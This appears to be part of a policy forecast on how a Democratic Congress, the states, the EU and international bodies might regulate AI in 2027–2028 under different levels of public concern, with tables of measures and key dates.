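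New York was also the only state to have passed a data-center moratorium by the end of October, according to Mills and Curi. The national halt that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want has little chance under Trump. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a narrower bill that would combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

Proposals for displaced workers are less developed. Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2025 to make employers report layoffs caused by AI, which would improve the data but give no money to people who lost their jobs. Sanders has proposed a public fund of AI stock that would raise a lot of money, and few proposals fall between these two in scale. Policy on child safety is further along. California has required companion chatbots to have procedures for suicidal users since January 2026, and Hawley and Blumenthal have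 proposed barring minors from such chatbots nationally.

### What Democrats can do with their majorities

Senate Democrats began competing over AI within weeks of the midterms. In a letter on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted them to support independent testing and a select committee on AI, and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, developer liability and a joint committee of both chambers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

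Congress will therefore take up AI in 2027 even if voters' priorities don't change. But the letter estimated that Democrats would likely hold at most 56 Senate seats. They would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and at least eleven to override a veto, which also takes two-thirds of the House. The budget procedure used to pass the 2022 climate law avoids the 60-vote requirement, but the president can still veto the bill.

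Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's consent, so oversight will change first. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee knew its subject well, but it became a close ally of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A permanent AI committee would give Congress expertise it badly needs, but it would also give companies one small group of legislators to win over.

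### Proposals outside the United States

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI companies, and they don't depend on American voters or Trump's signature. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

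Britain and the United Nations can propose international AI rules but can't impose them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Governments could probably meet both timetables with a statement of principles. A binding treaty by the end of 2027 would be extraordinarily fast, and approving one in the United States Senate would require a two-thirds vote.

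### Which measures need public attention?

The table sorts proposals by how much voter support they need. Public attention can also change what a measure does, usually because legislators hastily broaden it or aim it at whatever voters are angry about.

| Measure | Does it need wide public attention? | How attention could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and technical standards | No | Companies might have to report so much that officials miss serious cases |
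| Independent testing | No, unless testers can block a release | Legislators might test for the last accident instead of the next one |
| Child-safety rules | Not much, because both parties support them | Age checks could extend to every adult user |
| Limits on data centers | Local attention is often enough | Bans might only move construction elsewhere |
| Preemption of state laws | No, and attention makes it harder | Sponsors might hide it in a popular safety bill |
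| Large programmes for displaced workers | Yes | Help might go only to workers who can prove that AI took their jobs |
| Taxes on AI profits, or public ownership | Yes | A tax might punish useful automation more than high profits |
| A pause, or a ban on recursive self-improvement | Yes | A vague definition could cover ordinary software work or miss the dangerous kind |

California's and New York's safety laws are good evidence that incident-reporting requirements can pass without much public attention. The evidence on taxes is weaker and mostly consists of Leicht's argument about lobbying.

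The ban on recursive self-improvement shows why definitions matter. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the most advanced models already write their own internal code, so a law that banned AI from contributing to its successors would outlaw much of what the companies do every day. If the law banned only fully autonomous improvement, companies might be able to comply by having one engineer click "approve". Legislators could find a workable definition in between, but probably not if they were drafting the law in the week after an accident.

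### If AI stays near 1–2%

This was the most likely path in the worked forecast for January 2028. No past case is similar enough to AI to show conclusively what governments would do on any of the paths, so the answers are matters of judgment.

With AI near 1–2%, Congress would probably hold many hearings and pass a few narrow laws. The best candidates are measures Trump could accept, such as child protection, money for government testing, and tighter controls on chip exports. Trump's legislative framework of March 2026 covered child protection and preparing workers for AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On chips, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that smugglers had got the company's products into China, the Associated Press reported. Sponsors would probably attach these measures to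 the annual defence bill or to spending bills, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

States would go further, especially on data centers, because the new governors who campaigned on the issue can act on it even if the Gallup figure doesn't rise.

A deal on preemption is also most plausible on this path. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Companies want one set of rules, and some Democrats would accept a temporary freeze on state laws in exchange for compulsory testing. Committee chairs, company lawyers and safety groups would settle the details with few voters watching. Who writes the definitions would matter a great deal, though Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, went too far when he said on X that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

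Proposals for a pause, a tax on AI profits and public ownership would stall. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith, and that loss could add to legislators' caution.

AI wouldn't push much off the agenda outside the committees that deal with technology. In those committees, bills on privacy and competition would wait longer. Van Hollen wants the Senate to consider one of these, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, along with the AI bills, but the Senate may not have time for both.

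### If AI rises to about 5%

A gradual rise to 5%, most likely caused by job losses, would probably overlap with the presidential primaries, so candidates and governors would have more influence over the policy agenda than committee chairs.

The measures most likely to advance would be compulsory reporting of AI layoffs, larger retraining programmes, mandatory independent evaluation of models, and rules to stop data centers from raising household electricity bills. Voters would probably still rank prices above AI, so Democrats would have good reason to present these measures as help with the cost of living, as they did with their climate law in 2022. Preemption would stall unless it came with much stronger federal rules, because opponents could more easily explain to voters what they would lose.

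More attention could also make a federal law less likely. In February 2024, when immigration was at the top of Gallup's list, senators from both parties negotiated a border bill that gave Republicans much of what they had asked for. Trump, then a candidate, told Republicans to reject it, and it failed by 49 votes to 50. Many observers concluded that he wanted to campaign on the issue. In 2028, Democrats might likewise prefer campaigning on AI to a compromise that Trump could sign and take credit for.

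If voters trusted Democrats only slightly more than Republicans on AI, Democrats might gain more from passing a law than from waiting for a Democratic president. Waiting would look more attractive if their lead were wide. Trump would have the opposite incentive, and might sign a law to take the issue away from them. The border bill is only one case, but it is a good reason not to assume that there would be more federal law at 5% than at 1%.

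Proposals for taxes and public ownership would probably get into campaign plans and party platforms but not into law. Their details would still matter, because the winner might feel bound by them in 2029.

Mid-ranked domestic issues are the most likely to lose attention, as they did in 2001. Some would lose more than others because of how Congress is organised. A single Senate committee handles health, education and labour, so weeks spent on AI and jobs would leave it less time for drug prices and student loans.

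### If AI passes 10% after a shock

Congress's response to a shock would depend on the kind of shock. An accident caused by an AI agent would favour the strictest safety proposals already in writing, including the September draft's power to block unsafe models. The White House would shape the response in the first days, followed by security officials and whichever senators had a bill ready. Trump might sign a bill he would have vetoed a month earlier, but he might also insist on preemption or new powers for the security agencies. Voluntary schemes would be hard to defend if the company responsible had signed one.

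International agreement would also become easier if the accident crossed borders. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that September governments had adopted a treaty that obliges countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on the subject. A similar treaty on AI incidents could realistically follow a shock. Agreement on a global pause would be much harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was open to a "truly global" and verifiable pause but thought it unlikely, according to Newsweek.

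A wave of layoffs would lead to spending instead. In March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency over the coronavirus, Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0, and Democrats controlled the House. The law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Congress chose a flat sum mainly because many states' computers were too old to calculate a share of each person's lost wages. As a result, many low-paid workers got more than they had earned at work.

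This suggests that a divided government can help displaced workers. It gives less reason to expect a permanent programme, because the extra $600 ended on schedule while the parties argued over what should replace it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might need help for much longer than workers whose restaurant had closed for the spring.

Proposals about AI would also compete with one another. After an accident, Congress could take up safety bills ahead of chatbot rules for children and aid for displaced workers. After mass layoffs, it might postpone work on model testing. If AI companies' share prices crashed, most voters would call it an economic problem, and Congress would argue about bailouts. House Democrats have already drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies, Mills and Curi reported.

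Outside AI, the losers would probably be much the same as at 5%, but they would lose more. Emergency spending would also leave less money for other programmes.

### The dates that matter

| Date | What happens | What it means for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Developers face a second state's rules on incidents |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress begins | Old bills die and Democrats take over the committees |
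| January to June 2027 | Most state legislatures meet | Main chance for new state laws; Texas has no other regular session before the election |
| September and October 2027 | California's legislature finishes and its new governor signs or vetoes bills | Likely test of whether the state will go beyond SB 53 |
| 30 September 2027 and 2028 | Federal funding expires | Spending bills can carry AI measures |
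| November 2027 | Guterres's one-year deadline | Governments agree on a framework or miss the date |
| December 2027 | Congress usually finishes its defence bill | Probably the best vehicle for testing and export rules |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | Candidates' AI promises harden |
| Summer 2028 | Party conventions | Delegates adopt platforms |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | Outgoing Congress has eight weeks left |
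| 3 and 20 January 2029 | New Congress, then new president | Unfinished bills die and executive orders become easy to reverse |

The timing of a shock would matter as much as its size. Congress would have more than a year to write a law before campaigning took up most of its time if the shock came in spring 2027. If it came in late September 2028, most members would be at home campaigning, and the response before the election would probably be an executive order and many campaign promises. Congress could still act in the eight weeks after the election, or leave the subject to the next president.

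People who want to influence the president elected in 2028 should start well before the conventions. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, published its Project 2025 handbook in April 2023, 19 months before the 2024 election, and many of Trump's first orders in 2025 matched it. The equivalent date for the 2028 election is April 2027. A new president has 74 days between election and inauguration, which is too little time to design a testing agency from scratch.

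### Preparations and bets

Some preparations would be useful on all three paths. The most obvious is to write complete bills on testing and incident reporting that specify which models they cover, who does the testing and who pays. With AI near 1%, a sponsor could attach one to the defence bill. After a shock, the same text would compete with whatever the security agencies had ready. Any emergency version should include an expiry date and require public evidence on how officials have used their new powers.

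Training independent testers early is also worthwhile, because Congress could require evaluations of every advanced model faster than several hundred people could learn to do them. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that AI companies should expect some action on safety and build up their internal controls now.

The best preparations for workers may be dull administrative ones. States could replace the computer systems that limited unemployment benefits in 2020, and the federal government could collect reliable figures on jobs lost to AI. Both would help even in a recession unrelated to AI.

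The success of a campaign for a national pause depends mostly on a shock. The campaign would need to overcome Trump's veto and win over voters who now put prices first. It could still be worthwhile to someone who thinks the danger is extreme, but its supporters should expect that it will probably fail before 2029. Detailed plans for taxing AI profits depend instead on a rise to at least 5%, and they take less effort because a few economists can write one and wait.

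Whether a company or a state legislator should support federal preemption of state AI laws depends on how important they expect AI to become politically. A company that expects AI to become a top issue should accept strict federal rules now, before voters demand stricter ones. A state legislator with the same expectation should refuse to give up state powers, because a better offer will come later. A deal is most likely if the company fears a public backlash and the legislator doesn't expect one.
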